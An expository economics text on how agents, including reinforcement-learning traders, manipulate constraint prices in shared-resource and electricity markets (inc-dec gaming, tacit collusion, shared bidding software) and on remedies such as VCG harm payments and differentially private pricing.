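None of these experiments used an update rule that carries the price over from one round to the next. Sellers who hold back output get a higher price in the same round, but A and B must accept losses for several rounds before they benefit, and learners that experiment independently may give up before then. Dai and colleagues' Q-learning agents did face a price that carried over between rounds, but they paid nothing for the resource.

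Random variation also makes a zero price hard to maintain, because the price can rise from zero but cannot fall below it. If total use is randomly one unit above or below capacity and η = 0.02, the price averages about 0.15 after 100 rounds, and A pays about 0.90 per round. To keep the price near zero, A and B would have to leave some capacity unused.

The number of agents probably matters too. Collusion among Keppo and colleagues' agents almost disappeared with five sellers, and many shared resources have more users than that. But in Deshpande and Jacobson's markets, the largest firms did most of the holding back, so a few large users might be able to lower a constraint price even if small users didn't take part. The small users would also pay less and could take some of the capacity the large ones left.

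This kind of collusion is a danger only if each agent is penalized for its own use, because the group penalty is already zero when total use equals the limit.

A direct test could adapt Calvano and colleagues' forced price cut by making A take 2 extra units for one round and observing B's response. If the price starts at 1 and B is a price-taker, the price rises to 1.04 and B cuts its use from 4 units to 3.85. If B is punishing A, it uses more despite the higher price. This difference would make collusion easier to recognise than among sellers who set prices, where an honest competitor may also lower its price when a rival does.

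## Electricity markets: gaming and collusion over grid constraint prices

Generators that export power from a region share the same transmission lines, and each line can carry only a limited amount of power. When a line is full, the price of power rises at one end and falls at the other, and generators can profit from both changes.

### A price for every node

Suppose a grid has two nodes, North and South, joined by a line that can carry 60 megawatts (MW). All the demand, 120 MW, is in South. The plants are as follows:

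| Plants | Capacity (MW) | Cost per MWh | Cheapest feasible output (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, cheap | 80 | €20 | 60 |
| North, old | 30 | €60 | 0 |
| South, medium-cost | 50 | €50 | 50 |
| South, peaking | 40 | €80 | 10 |

Under locational marginal pricing, also called nodal pricing, generators submit offers and the market operator solves an optimisation problem to find the outputs that meet demand at the lowest offered cost without overloading a line. At every node, local output plus net inflow must equal local demand. The dual variable of this power balance is the node's price, the cost of serving one more megawatt there.

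If everyone offers power at cost, the price is €20 in North and €80 in South. The €60 difference is the line's constraint price. If the line could carry 61 MW, a northern plant would replace one megawatt from a southern peaking plant and save €60 an hour. The operator recalculates these prices from new offers in every interval, so an offer affects the price immediately, as a bid does in the Kelly mechanism.

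If South needed only 55 MW, the line would not be full, both prices would be €20, and a southern plant asking more than that would sell nothing. At 120 MW, South needs 60 MW from its own plants. The medium-cost plants can supply only 50 MW, so the other 10 MW must come from peaking plants. A firm that owned all the peaking plants would therefore be indispensable, even with only a fifth of the grid's capacity. By asking €300 instead of €80, it would make a profit of €2,200 an hour instead of nothing. If the line could carry 75 MW, South would not need the firm, and the price there would be €50.

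### Creating congestion and getting paid to relieve it

Most European countries have a single day-ahead price for the whole country. Such a zonal market ignores the lines inside the zone, so its schedule may overload them. If it does, the grid operator has to redispatch, paying plants beyond the overloaded line to produce more and having plants behind it produce less. In some countries, including Great Britain, Italy and Sweden, a second market sets the prices for these changes.

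Generators that expect redispatch can play the increase-decrease game, or inc-dec game. Holmberg (2024), in *The inc-dec game and how to mitigate it*, works out the equilibrium in a model with two nodes. Applied to the example, with every type of plant divided among many small owners, the game goes as follows:

1. The old northern plants offer power at €20, although producing it would cost them €60. They don't intend to produce it.
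2. The southern plants refuse to sell day-ahead for less than €80, because they expect to get €80 in the redispatch market.
3. The day-ahead market schedules all 110 MW of northern capacity and 10 MW from South, at a price of €80.
4. The line can carry only 60 MW, so the operator buys 50 MW more in South at €80 and lets northern plants buy back 50 MW at €20.

The old plants sell 30 MW at €80 and buy it back at €20, which earns them €1,800 an hour without producing anything. The same plants produce the same amounts in all three cases below, but consumers pay very different totals:

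| | Nodal prices | One price, offers at cost | One price, inc-dec game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead price | €20 and €80 | €50 | €80 |
| Scheduled flow on the line (MW) | 60 | 80 | 110 |
| Redispatch cost per hour | €0 | €1,200 | €3,000 |
| Total cost to consumers per hour | €6,000 | €7,200 | €12,600 |

The nodal total assumes the operator returns the €3,600 it collects from the price difference across the line. Even if it kept that money, consumers would pay less than under the inc-dec game.

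The game also rewards building plants in the wrong place. A new plant with a cost of €60 per MWh would earn €20 per MWh in South, where the grid needs it, but €60 per MWh in North for standing idle.

Each generator in this example takes the two market prices as given and trades on the difference. Hirth and Schlecht, in *Market-Based Redispatch in Zonal Electricity Markets*, also argue that the game needs no market power and blame the inconsistent design of the two markets. Breaking up large firms would therefore not end it. CEER (2024), the association of European energy regulators, describes these as opportunities "that rational agents will eventually exploit".

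Market power makes the game more profitable, because a large northern firm can push down the price it pays to buy power back. Holmberg cites Pavlovic and colleagues, who argue that the game would be a much smaller problem without local market power.

In theory, a small change can stop the game. If the operator contracts 15 MW in South before the day-ahead market opens, that power and the 110 MW from North more than cover demand, so the day-ahead price drops to €20. The operator pays the southern plants €60 per MWh on top of that price but saves the same amount on redispatch. Consumers' total cost falls from €12,600 to €6,000. The result depends on Holmberg's assumptions that demand is known in advance and that plants can change their output at no cost.

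### California, Great Britain and Italy

According to the Hertie School, California set up a market with two price zones after liberalising electricity in 1996–98 and managed congestion within the zones through a form of market-based redispatch. The trading company Enron made the inc-dec game infamous there during the energy crisis of 2000–2001. The game had already appeared in PJM, a market centred on Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland. Holmberg reports that every deregulated US market has since moved to nodal pricing, largely to stop such gaming.

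Great Britain merged the Scottish market with that of England and Wales in 2005, and the lines between Scotland and England became a bottleneck. The regulator Ofgem estimated in 2011 that inc-dec gaming at this boundary had added £19–36 million to redispatch costs. Firms exploiting local market power there had added £106–115 million. These figures support Pavlovic and colleagues' view that market power causes most of the harm in practice.

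Wind farms can game the market by overstating how much power they can produce. If the operator then tells them to cut production, they profit from forgoing output they could not have delivered. Holmberg cites a Bloomberg estimate that this costs British consumers about £100 million a year.

Italy's costs for redispatch and similar measures fell from €1,055 million in 2021 to €63 million in 2022, after the country improved its grid, forecasts and price zones. With less congestion, market participants also had less to gain from gaming, which reduced congestion further.

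Austria and Germany avoid much of this gaming by paying plants a regulated estimate of their redispatch costs. Hirth and colleagues estimated that redispatch volumes would grow by 300–700% if Germany switched to market-based payments.

### Buyers can play too

A buyer behind a full import line can play the game in reverse. It buys more than it needs day-ahead and gets paid to give the excess back. Silani and Tindemans (2024), in *Stochastic Mean Field Game for Strategic Bidding of Consumers*, analyse a population of consumers so large that none affects the price. Each consumer's best day-ahead bid for a unit of power is

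expected value of max(own value of the unit, redispatch price)

Suppose a unit of power is worth €30 to a consumer, and there is a 50% chance of congestion with a redispatch price of €80. The best bid is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = €55, nearly twice its value to the consumer.

The strategy can backfire when prices are uncertain. *Mitigating Increase-Decrease Gaming with Alternative Connection Agreements* (Van der Holst, Swarts et al., 2025) simulates a company that charges 15,000 electric cars and receives €100 for every MWh it gives up. On one of two simulated days, the company expected gaming to save it €404. But day-ahead prices were close to €100, so it made little profit on the power it gave up, and gaming raised its average costs by 16.4%.

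Gaming raised the grid operator's costs on both days. A contract let the operator limit the company's connection for three hours a day, chosen before the day-ahead market closed. This cut redispatch costs by 24%, or by 31% if the operator anticipated the gaming when it chose the hours.

### Learning agents that find the game

The companies in these models calculate their best strategy, whereas the agents in *Arbitrage Tactics in Local Markets via Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Montazeri and colleagues, 2025) find theirs by trial and error. Ten aggregators, which are companies that trade on behalf of groups of households, share a small local grid. They trade first in a day-ahead market that ignores the grid's limits, and then in a second market where the grid operator buys changes in output to stay within those limits.

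Each aggregator uses one learning program per market. In the baseline, each program maximises the profit from its own market. In the other version, the day-ahead program maximises the aggregator's total profit. When only the largest aggregator used this version, it learned to withhold generation from the day-ahead market and buy more expensive power from outside. This put strain on the grid, which the operator then paid it to relieve. In one test week it sold the operator 29.9 MWh of adjustments, compared with 17.8 MWh in the baseline. Over twelve test weeks its average results were:

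| | Separate goals | Total profit as the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead market | about −€5 | −€92 |
| Second market and balancing payments | €662 | €1,335 |

When all ten aggregators pursued total profit, their combined profit was 40.6% higher than in the baseline. Van der Holst and colleagues point out that agents in this and a similar study learned the game without knowing the network or other participants' costs.

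A program's goal determined whether it caused congestion. A program rewarded only for day-ahead profit had no reason to do so, just as a myopic agent has no reason to hold back for a lower price later. But companies care about total profit, so they are unlikely to keep the goals separate voluntarily.

When Zhang and colleagues moved the largest aggregator to another node, its gain from the strategy fell from about €10,000 to €3,000. These agents were therefore exploiting local market power as well as the inconsistency between the two markets.

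### Testing four learning generators for collusion

Nodal pricing removes the inconsistency that the inc-dec game exploits, but generators may still collude. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) trained four generators in a nodal market with seven nodes. They adapted the network from an earlier study, where it was designed to allow strong collusion.

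The generators have capacities of 35 to 42 MW. After each round, a generator sees its own output and profit and the price at every node, but not the others' offers or profits. Its offer price starts at its true cost for the first units and rises with output, and the generator learns only how steeply the price rises. The price cap is €4,000 per MWh. Each market ran for 100,000 rounds with a discount factor of 0.99, and demand and costs never changed.

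Seredyński and Tsaousoglou trained the agents in 18 markets, combining three levels of demand, three levels of cost differences between generators, and a grid with or without line limits. Prices were generally only modestly above the competitive level when the grid had no line limits. Markups were much larger with line limits, and they increased with higher demand and with more similar generator costs.

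The capacities help explain this. Total capacity is 157 MW and demand is at most 96 MW, so without line limits any three generators could supply everyone. Line limits can make a particular generator indispensable, such as the owner of the peaking plants in South. High prices alone are therefore not evidence of collusion in these markets.

To separate collusion from market power, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou applied three tests to trained agents:

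- **Punishment of deviation.** They forced one generator to make the most profitable offer for the current round, assuming that the others would repeat their last offers. Colluding generators should respond with lower offers that cut the deviator's profit, and later return to their old offers.
- **Dependence on patience and memory.** They retrained the agents with a very low discount factor and very little memory. If collusion depends on threats, it should weaken.
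- **Short-run profit from deviating.** Starting from the learned offers, the generators took turns switching to their best response. Under collusion, the first to deviate should gain initially but end up with less than before.

The tests covered three of the 18 markets, all with line limits. In these three, behaviour was reasonably stable, offers were not stuck at the maximum, and a generator could gain by deviating.

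| Demand | Cost differences | Punishment | Patience and memory | Short-run profit | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Yes | Yes | Yes | Consistent with collusion |
| Low | Medium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Consistent with collusion |
| Medium | High | No | No | No | Market power |

In the low-demand market with high cost differences, all three rivals lowered their offers after the deviation and later raised them again. With medium cost differences, two rivals punished the deviator while the third barely reacted. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou suggest the third was free-riding, because the other two had enough competitive capacity to punish the deviator on their own.

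In the medium-demand market, the generator that deviated kept its gain because no other generator responded. Prices there were also above the competitive level, but the generators didn't need the threat of punishment to sustain them. Higher demand increased markups, but the signs of collusion appeared only at low demand. This is probably because generators with spare capacity can punish a rival by producing more, whereas at higher demand the line limits already give some generators market power.

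The "yes" for patience and memory is weaker than it looks. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou expected short-sighted agents to make lower offers, but offers did not fall consistently in any of the three markets. Punishment did disappear in the two low-demand markets. If offers stay about as high without punishment, the threat of it can't be the main thing keeping them high. By contrast, Calvano and colleagues' sellers lost most of their extra profit when they discounted the future heavily. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou acknowledge that market power also supports the high prices in the low-demand markets.

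The training method also limits what the experiment shows about competing firms. Each agent had a critic, a component that evaluates the agent's actions during training, and the critics could use joint information about the market. The agents submitted their final offers without communicating, but real competitors would not normally train their software on shared information.

### Batteries that share a bidding program

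Competing firms may also buy their bidding software from the same company. In *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, Eschenbaum (2026) studied large batteries in Australia, which submit offers for every five-minute interval. Two programs, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, control two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software provider is known.

The study looked at evening hours in which part of a battery's capacity went unsold because its asking price was too high. Eschenbaum lowered the asking price, recalculated the market outcome, and compared the battery's profit with that of other batteries. The original offers often prevented profitable sales that would have reduced the profits of batteries with different owners but the same software. The best fit to the offers gave these rivals' profits almost the same weight as the battery's own.

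The effect appeared only when one provider controlled more than about 30% of the battery capacity offered near the market price. Each of 500 comparison groups of batteries with different software explained the offers less well. Eschenbaum estimates that the effect costs consumers about $5.5 million a year.

The study shows that an operator who looks only at ownership can miss a concentration of control. The same would apply if many small users of a shared resource delegated their decisions to one program. The study doesn't show how the software came to behave as it did, so it isn't evidence that separate learners discovered collusion.

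In July 2025, the market operator began publishing how much energy the batteries in each region held. This made batteries better at saving energy for times of scarcity, but it also made offers from batteries with the same software move together more closely.

### High prices for sellers, low prices for users

Unlike A and B, generators hold back output to raise a price, and they benefit in the same interval. They also have more to gain. A and B can save at most the 10 they pay per round, but the owner of the peaking plants in South could raise the price from €80 to the cap, which is €4,000 in Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's market.

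Manipulation by users is harder to notice than manipulation by power plants. When a plant withholds output, prices rise and supply becomes scarce, but when A and B hold back, they stay within the limit. A regulator can also compare a plant's offers with its estimated fuel costs, while the operator of a shared resource usually can't tell what a unit is worth to A.

The side effects of punishment also differ. Generators punish a rival by offering cheaper power, which benefits consumers, whereas users punish by taking more of the resource, which can push total use over the shared limit. In the earlier example, B would punish by taking ten times the capacity. If the limit is there for safety, such a punishment could do more harm than the collusion it enforces.

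However, users don't always gain by holding back. If an operator pays them to give up units they have booked, they have a reason to book more than they need, as the car-charging company did.

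## Price rules that limit each agent's influence

Under a common price, A gains by demanding fewer units because each unit it gives up lowers the price of all its other units. An operator can remove this incentive by charging A separately for each unit, or weaken it by adding enough noise to the price that no agent can reliably shift it.

### Charging each agent for the harm it does

Suppose A and B report their utility functions, and the operator gives them the amounts that are efficient according to those reports. It then charges each agent for the utility that its presence costs the other. B would have all 10 units without A but has only 4 with it, so A pays

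4 ln 10 − 4 ln 4 = 3.67

B pays 6 ln 10 − 6 ln 6 = 3.06. Economists call these Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, trace the idea to William Vickrey, who in 1961 found a pricing rule that makes truthful reporting a bidder's best choice whatever the others do. The corrected airline bill follows the same principle.

If A has taken x units, its next unit costs 4/(10 − x). This price starts at 0.40 and reaches 1 when A has taken 6 units, at which point another unit is also worth 1 to A. A therefore chooses to stop at 6. Taking fewer would save A only the price of the units it gave up.

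A also has a more general reason to be honest. Its payoff after paying is its own utility plus B's, minus 4 ln 10, a term A can't influence, so it can gain only by raising total utility. If A imitated an agent with a utility of 3.29 ln x, as the fully patient manipulator in effect does, it would get 4.51 units and end up 0.44 worse off, which is exactly the loss in total utility.

| | Common price, honest agents | Common price, fully patient A | Harm payments |
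|---|---|---|---|
| A's units | 6.00 | 4.51 | 6.00 |
| A pays | 6.00 | 3.29 | 3.67 |
| B pays | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.06 |
| Operator's revenue | 10.00 | 7.29 | 6.73 |
| Total utility | 16.30 | 15.85 | 16.30 |

The operator earns less from honest agents under harm payments than it would from a patient manipulator at a common price. A, the larger user, also pays a lower average rate than B, at 0.61 per unit compared with 0.77.

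Harm payments also discourage free-riding. In the earlier example, C and D had to cut 2 units between them, and cutting y units cost an agent y²/2. If C were absent, D wouldn't have to cut anything. If C is present and cuts y units, D has to cut the other 2 − y, so C pays (2 − y)²/2 on top of its own loss. C's total cost is 1 if it cuts one unit and 2 if it refuses to cut. C therefore no longer gains by refusing, provided that its owner treats the payment as a real loss.

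Tanaka and colleagues prove that if an agent's costs could be any quadratic function, only payments of this type make honesty an equilibrium of an efficient scheme. The operator can still add an amount that doesn't depend on the agent's own behaviour, and it can charge more for behaviour that no honest agent would show.

### What the operator has to know

The operator needs B's whole utility function to calculate A's payment. Yang and Hajek (2007), in *VCG-Kelly Mechanisms for Allocation of Divisible Goods*, reduce the report to a single number. The operator treats an agent that submits w as if its utility were w·g(x), where g is a curve chosen in advance, and calculates the harm from these stand-in utilities. The Nash equilibria are efficient, and the operator can raise or lower its revenue by choosing a different curve. For A and B, some possible choices give:

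| Stand-in curve g(x) | Price of A's first unit | Price of A's last unit | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 0.63 | 1.00 | 8.14 |
| ln x | 0.40 | 1.00 | 6.73 |
| −1/x | 0.16 | 1.00 | 4.80 |

A gets 6 units in every row. The extra revenue comes from higher prices on A's early units, which don't affect where A stops buying. However, agents can no longer simply tell the truth. With the curve √x, A's best number depends on what B submits, so the agents have to find the equilibrium, as they do in the Kelly mechanism.

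Harm payments for a single round also leave out harm in later rounds. If the limit is a budget for the whole year, a unit that A uses today may deprive B of one in December. Dai and colleagues therefore include the constraint price in both the allocation and the payment, hold that price fixed for long stretches, and make occasional random offers that punish false reports. They prove that this mechanism has an equilibrium in which agents report almost truthfully in nearly all rounds.

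Freezing prices slows the operator's learning. Over T rounds, the welfare loss grows like T^(2/3), compared with √T when agents are honest. For 10,000 rounds, those figures are 464 and 100, before constants and logarithmic factors. Predicting demand from the agents' nearly honest reports reduces the loss to about √T.

### Truthful rules and agents that learn

A learning agent may not learn to be honest even when the price rule makes honesty optimal. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) studies two bidders who compete for one item in every round and whose values for it are fixed. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the loser's bid, which is the VCG payment for a single item.

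The bidders use multiplicative weights. The one with the higher value soon learns to bid above the other's value and wins every time. The runner-up then earns zero whatever it bids, so it has no incentive to raise its bids to its true value. Its average bid stays too low however long the auction runs, and the seller loses revenue.

Aggarwal and colleagues prove that in deterministic truthful auctions, the runner-up's bids don't reach its true value if the winner learns at least as fast as the runner-up. If the runner-up learns faster, its bids do reach its true value in many of these auctions, including the second-price auction. Aggarwal and colleagues also cite experiments in which Q-learning agents learned to bid truthfully in second-price auctions but colluded in first-price auctions.

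Random allocation solves the runner-up's problem. If a higher bid always brings a slightly higher chance of winning, every false bid lowers the bidder's expected payoff, and the learners converge to truthful bidding. But the item sometimes goes to a bidder who values it less. Over T rounds, a seller that never changes its rule loses revenue on the order of T^(3/4), or 1,000 for 10,000 rounds. A seller that starts with a randomised auction and switches to a second-price auction at a preset time loses about √T, or 100.

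A and B would learn to report truthfully more easily, because they share a divisible resource and every false report changes how much they get. A loses 0.20 if its report gets it 5 units instead of 6, but only 0.002 if its allocation is off by 0.1 units, so a noisy learner may still settle on a slightly false report.

### Letting the agents do the computation

B may be unable to write down its utility function, or unwilling to reveal it. Tanaka and colleagues therefore keep the ordinary update rule and add harm payments at the end:

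1. The operator runs the update rule with all the agents until the price settles. Nobody uses the resource or pays for it yet.
2. It repeats the run without each agent in turn. Without A, the price settles at 0.4 and B asks for all 10 units. Without B, it settles at 0.6.
3. Each agent reports what its allocation in each run would be worth to it, and the operator charges each agent for the harm it does to the others.

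This takes one extra run per agent, so a system with 100 agents needs 101 runs. The update rule only approaches the right price, so a small incentive to cheat remains, but the operator can make it arbitrarily small by running more rounds.

For each amount that A might take, there is a price at which the other agents would buy exactly the rest. Tanaka and colleagues prove that A's harm payment is the area under the curve of these prices, from zero to the amount A gets. If A is tiny, the curve is almost flat over that range, so the payment is close to the common price times A's use.

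Honest behaviour is a best response only if the other agents are honest too. In one example, two players must agree on a number, and each player's cost is the squared distance from its own target. The targets are 1 and 2, but the second player behaves as if its target were 3. If the first player follows the algorithm, they settle on 2 and the first player's cost, including the payment, is 1. If it pretends its target is 0, they settle on 1.5 and its cost falls to 0.5. Agents that are still learning could therefore give each other reasons to deviate.

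The operator also has to prevent agents from altering each other's messages or leaving before they are charged. If it can't repair a bad result afterwards, it may need to fine the whole group. For example, robots that should meet at one point each have a reason to stand still and let the others travel. Tanaka and colleagues charge each robot for the others' travel costs and fine all of them heavily if they end up too far apart. If one robot breaks down, the honest robots can be fined too.

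Tanaka, Farokhi and Langbort's earlier paper, *A Faithful Distributed Implementation of Dual Decomposition and Average Consensus Algorithms* (2013), shows how the fixed part of the payment matters. Two agents must together carry one unit of load, and carrying a share x costs an agent x²/2. At the ordinary price of 1/2, each carries half and makes a profit of 1/8. An agent that accepts only a third of the load raises the price to 2/3 and its own profit to 1/6.

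The rule in the earlier paper prevents this by charging each agent the other's cost. An honest agent loses 0.25 in total, and one that carries only a third of the load loses 0.28. But an agent that could leave would do so rather than lose 0.25. VCG payments would keep both agents in the scheme by paying each 3/8 for the load it takes off the other, which costs the operator 0.75 instead of the 0.50 it would pay at the ordinary price. In some settings, no scheme can be efficient, keep agents honest, attract voluntary participants and avoid a deficit all at once.

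### Partners and false names

Harm payments are designed for agents that act alone. Suppose A and B agree to report 0.6 ln x and 0.4 ln x. They still get 6 and 4 units, but their payments fall by 90% and the operator's revenue drops from 6.73 to 0.67. A has an incentive to break the agreement, because reporting truthfully would get it 9.4 units and a further gain of 1.9.

In the distributed version, A and B can collude without this risk. An agent's report in step 3 affects only the other agents' bills. A and B can each report that the other did it no harm. Both then pay nothing, and neither could gain by breaking the agreement.

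A single agent can also pose as several. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara prove that VCG payments are vulnerable to this in general, and that no efficient auction for combinations of goods is safe from it. For example, a computing job needs two processors and is worth 8 with both but nothing with one. Another user values each processor at 2. This user opens two accounts, each claiming that one processor is worth 8, and each account wins a processor. Without either account, the others' reported value would still be 8, so both accounts pay zero. Total utility is 4, whereas giving both processors to the job would have produced 8.

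Yokoo and colleagues also show that VCG payments are safe if each additional bidder adds less to the total value when more bidders are already present. The false accounts violate this condition because the first adds nothing and the second adds the job's full value of 8.

The condition holds for one divisible resource if every reported utility has diminishing returns. If A splits itself into two users, each with utility 3 ln x, it still gets 6 units in total but pays 4.99 instead of 3.67, because the operator charges each half for crowding out the other. The distributed version lacks this protection, because each half can report that the other did it no harm, and A then pays only 2.85.

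### Hiding each agent's influence in noise

An operator can keep a common price and make it insensitive to any one agent by computing it with differential privacy. A calculation is differentially private if changing one agent's report changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a tiny amount δ. The smaller ε is, the less one agent can affect the result. Differential privacy is usually used to protect personal data, but it also limits how much an agent can influence the price, because the price depends so little on any one report.

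*Jointly Private Convex Programming* (Hsu, Huang and colleagues, 2014) applies this to the update rule. Agents submit their utility functions, and a program simulates many rounds, adding random noise to the excess in each round before changing the price. It then averages the prices and allocations over the rounds. Each agent gets its average allocation, unless its best choice at the average price is worth more by over a tolerance α, in which case it gets that choice instead. Everyone pays the average price for each unit.

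At any given price, an honest agent gets nearly the best allocation available to it. A lie can help substantially only by shifting the price, and the noise limits how much it can do that. Hsu and colleagues prove that

expected payoff from lying ≤ e^ε × (expected payoff from honesty) + α(2e^ε − 1) + a term proportional to δ

If ε and α are both 0.1, an agent can gain at most 0.12 plus 10.5% of its honest payoff by lying, whatever the other agents report.

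The noise causes errors in the allocation. Suppose n agents share one resource, each uses at most 1 unit, and a unit is worth at most 1 to anyone. With probability 1 − β, the loss of total utility and the use above the limit are each at most R(2 + 1/α), where

R = (40√8 / ε) · ln(2n²/β) · √ln(n²/δ)

R hardly grows with n, so the error per agent shrinks as the population grows. With ε = α = 0.1, δ = one in a million and β = 5%, the guarantee is as follows:

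| Agents | Largest possible loss per agent |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.7 (no guarantee) |
| 10 million | 0.33 |
| 100 million | 0.039 |
| 1 billion | 0.0046 |

The theorem requires about 77 million agents to guarantee a loss below 0.05 per agent. Its constants are loose, and it assumes n² simulated rounds, which no operator could run at that scale. If the program ran only 100 rounds, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 6,700 units per round. That is less than 1% of a capacity of a million units, so a practical version might work with far fewer agents, though it would be useless for A and B, who share 10 units.

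Hsu, Huang and colleagues (2013), in *Private Matchings and Allocations*, earlier used noisy prices to distribute several types of goods. Their program posts prices that rise with a noisy count of bids, and each buyer can work out from those prices which good it gets. Keeping the loss below a fraction α per buyer requires roughly 1/(α³ε) copies of each good, or 10,000 copies at α = ε = 0.1, before logarithmic factors. They also prove that privacy is impossible at this accuracy if the number of copies is below the order of 1/√α. The scheme doesn't charge the posted prices, and it gives up some protection against lying in exchange for accuracy, so private prices don't guarantee honesty by themselves.

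If exceeding the limit would be dangerous, the operator can hold back some capacity to absorb the errors. *Optimal, Truthful, and Private Securities Lending* (2019) does this in an auction of shares that investors want to borrow. The auction's lending target is the full supply minus the largest possible counting error. If the noisy count causes the auction to allocate more shares than the target, the reserved shares cover the excess. Any reserved shares left over stay unused.

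Noise helps less than it may seem, because an agent in a market of millions usually has little influence on the price anyway. The noise guarantees this even in unusual cases, such as a market where nearly everyone has the same value and a small change in the price makes them all leave. The noise has to be large enough to hide the biggest user's influence, so a single large user undermines the guarantee. If one agent could use 1,000 units instead of 1, the operator would need 1,000 times as much noise.

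The guarantee is also weaker against groups. Ten agents acting together, or one agent with ten accounts, can change the probability of a result by a factor of e^(10ε), which is 2.7 at ε = 0.1. The 2014 theorem covers only a single calculation from submitted reports, not a live price that agents respond to in every round. The operator must also be able to verify how much of the resource each agent uses.

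### Choosing between the remedies

Slower updates, through a smaller step size or an averaged fee like the one proposed for Ethereum, need no reports and no individual bills. They compare with the other remedies as follows:

| | Harm payments | Harm payments, computed by the agents | Private prices | Slower updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation it stops | Holding back, underbidding and free-riding by one agent | The same, if the other agents are honest | Most of what one small agent can gain by shifting the price | Holding back by impatient agents |
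| Cost | Revenue of 6.73 instead of 10 in the example | The same revenue, plus one extra run per agent | Lost utility, and either overuse or idle capacity | More overuse before the price catches up with demand |
| Main assumptions | The operator learns the utility functions, and use now doesn't affect later rounds | Nobody leaves early or alters messages | Very many small users and verifiable use | Agents discount the future, and the price is fixed before they act |
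| Collusion | Fails | Fails, and colluders have no reason to cheat each other | Limits small groups only | Fails if the group is patient |
| One agent posing as many | Fails in general, but safe for one resource with diminishing returns | Fails | Weakens with each extra account | No effect, because the rule uses only total use |

The largest user's share is a good guide to whether individual bills justify the extra work. If all agents have logarithmic utilities, a user with 1% of the resource pays only 0.5% less under harm payments than at the common price, so an operator would gain little by collecting utility functions and calculating separate bills. For a user with 60%, like A, the reduction is 39%, which makes the work easier to justify.
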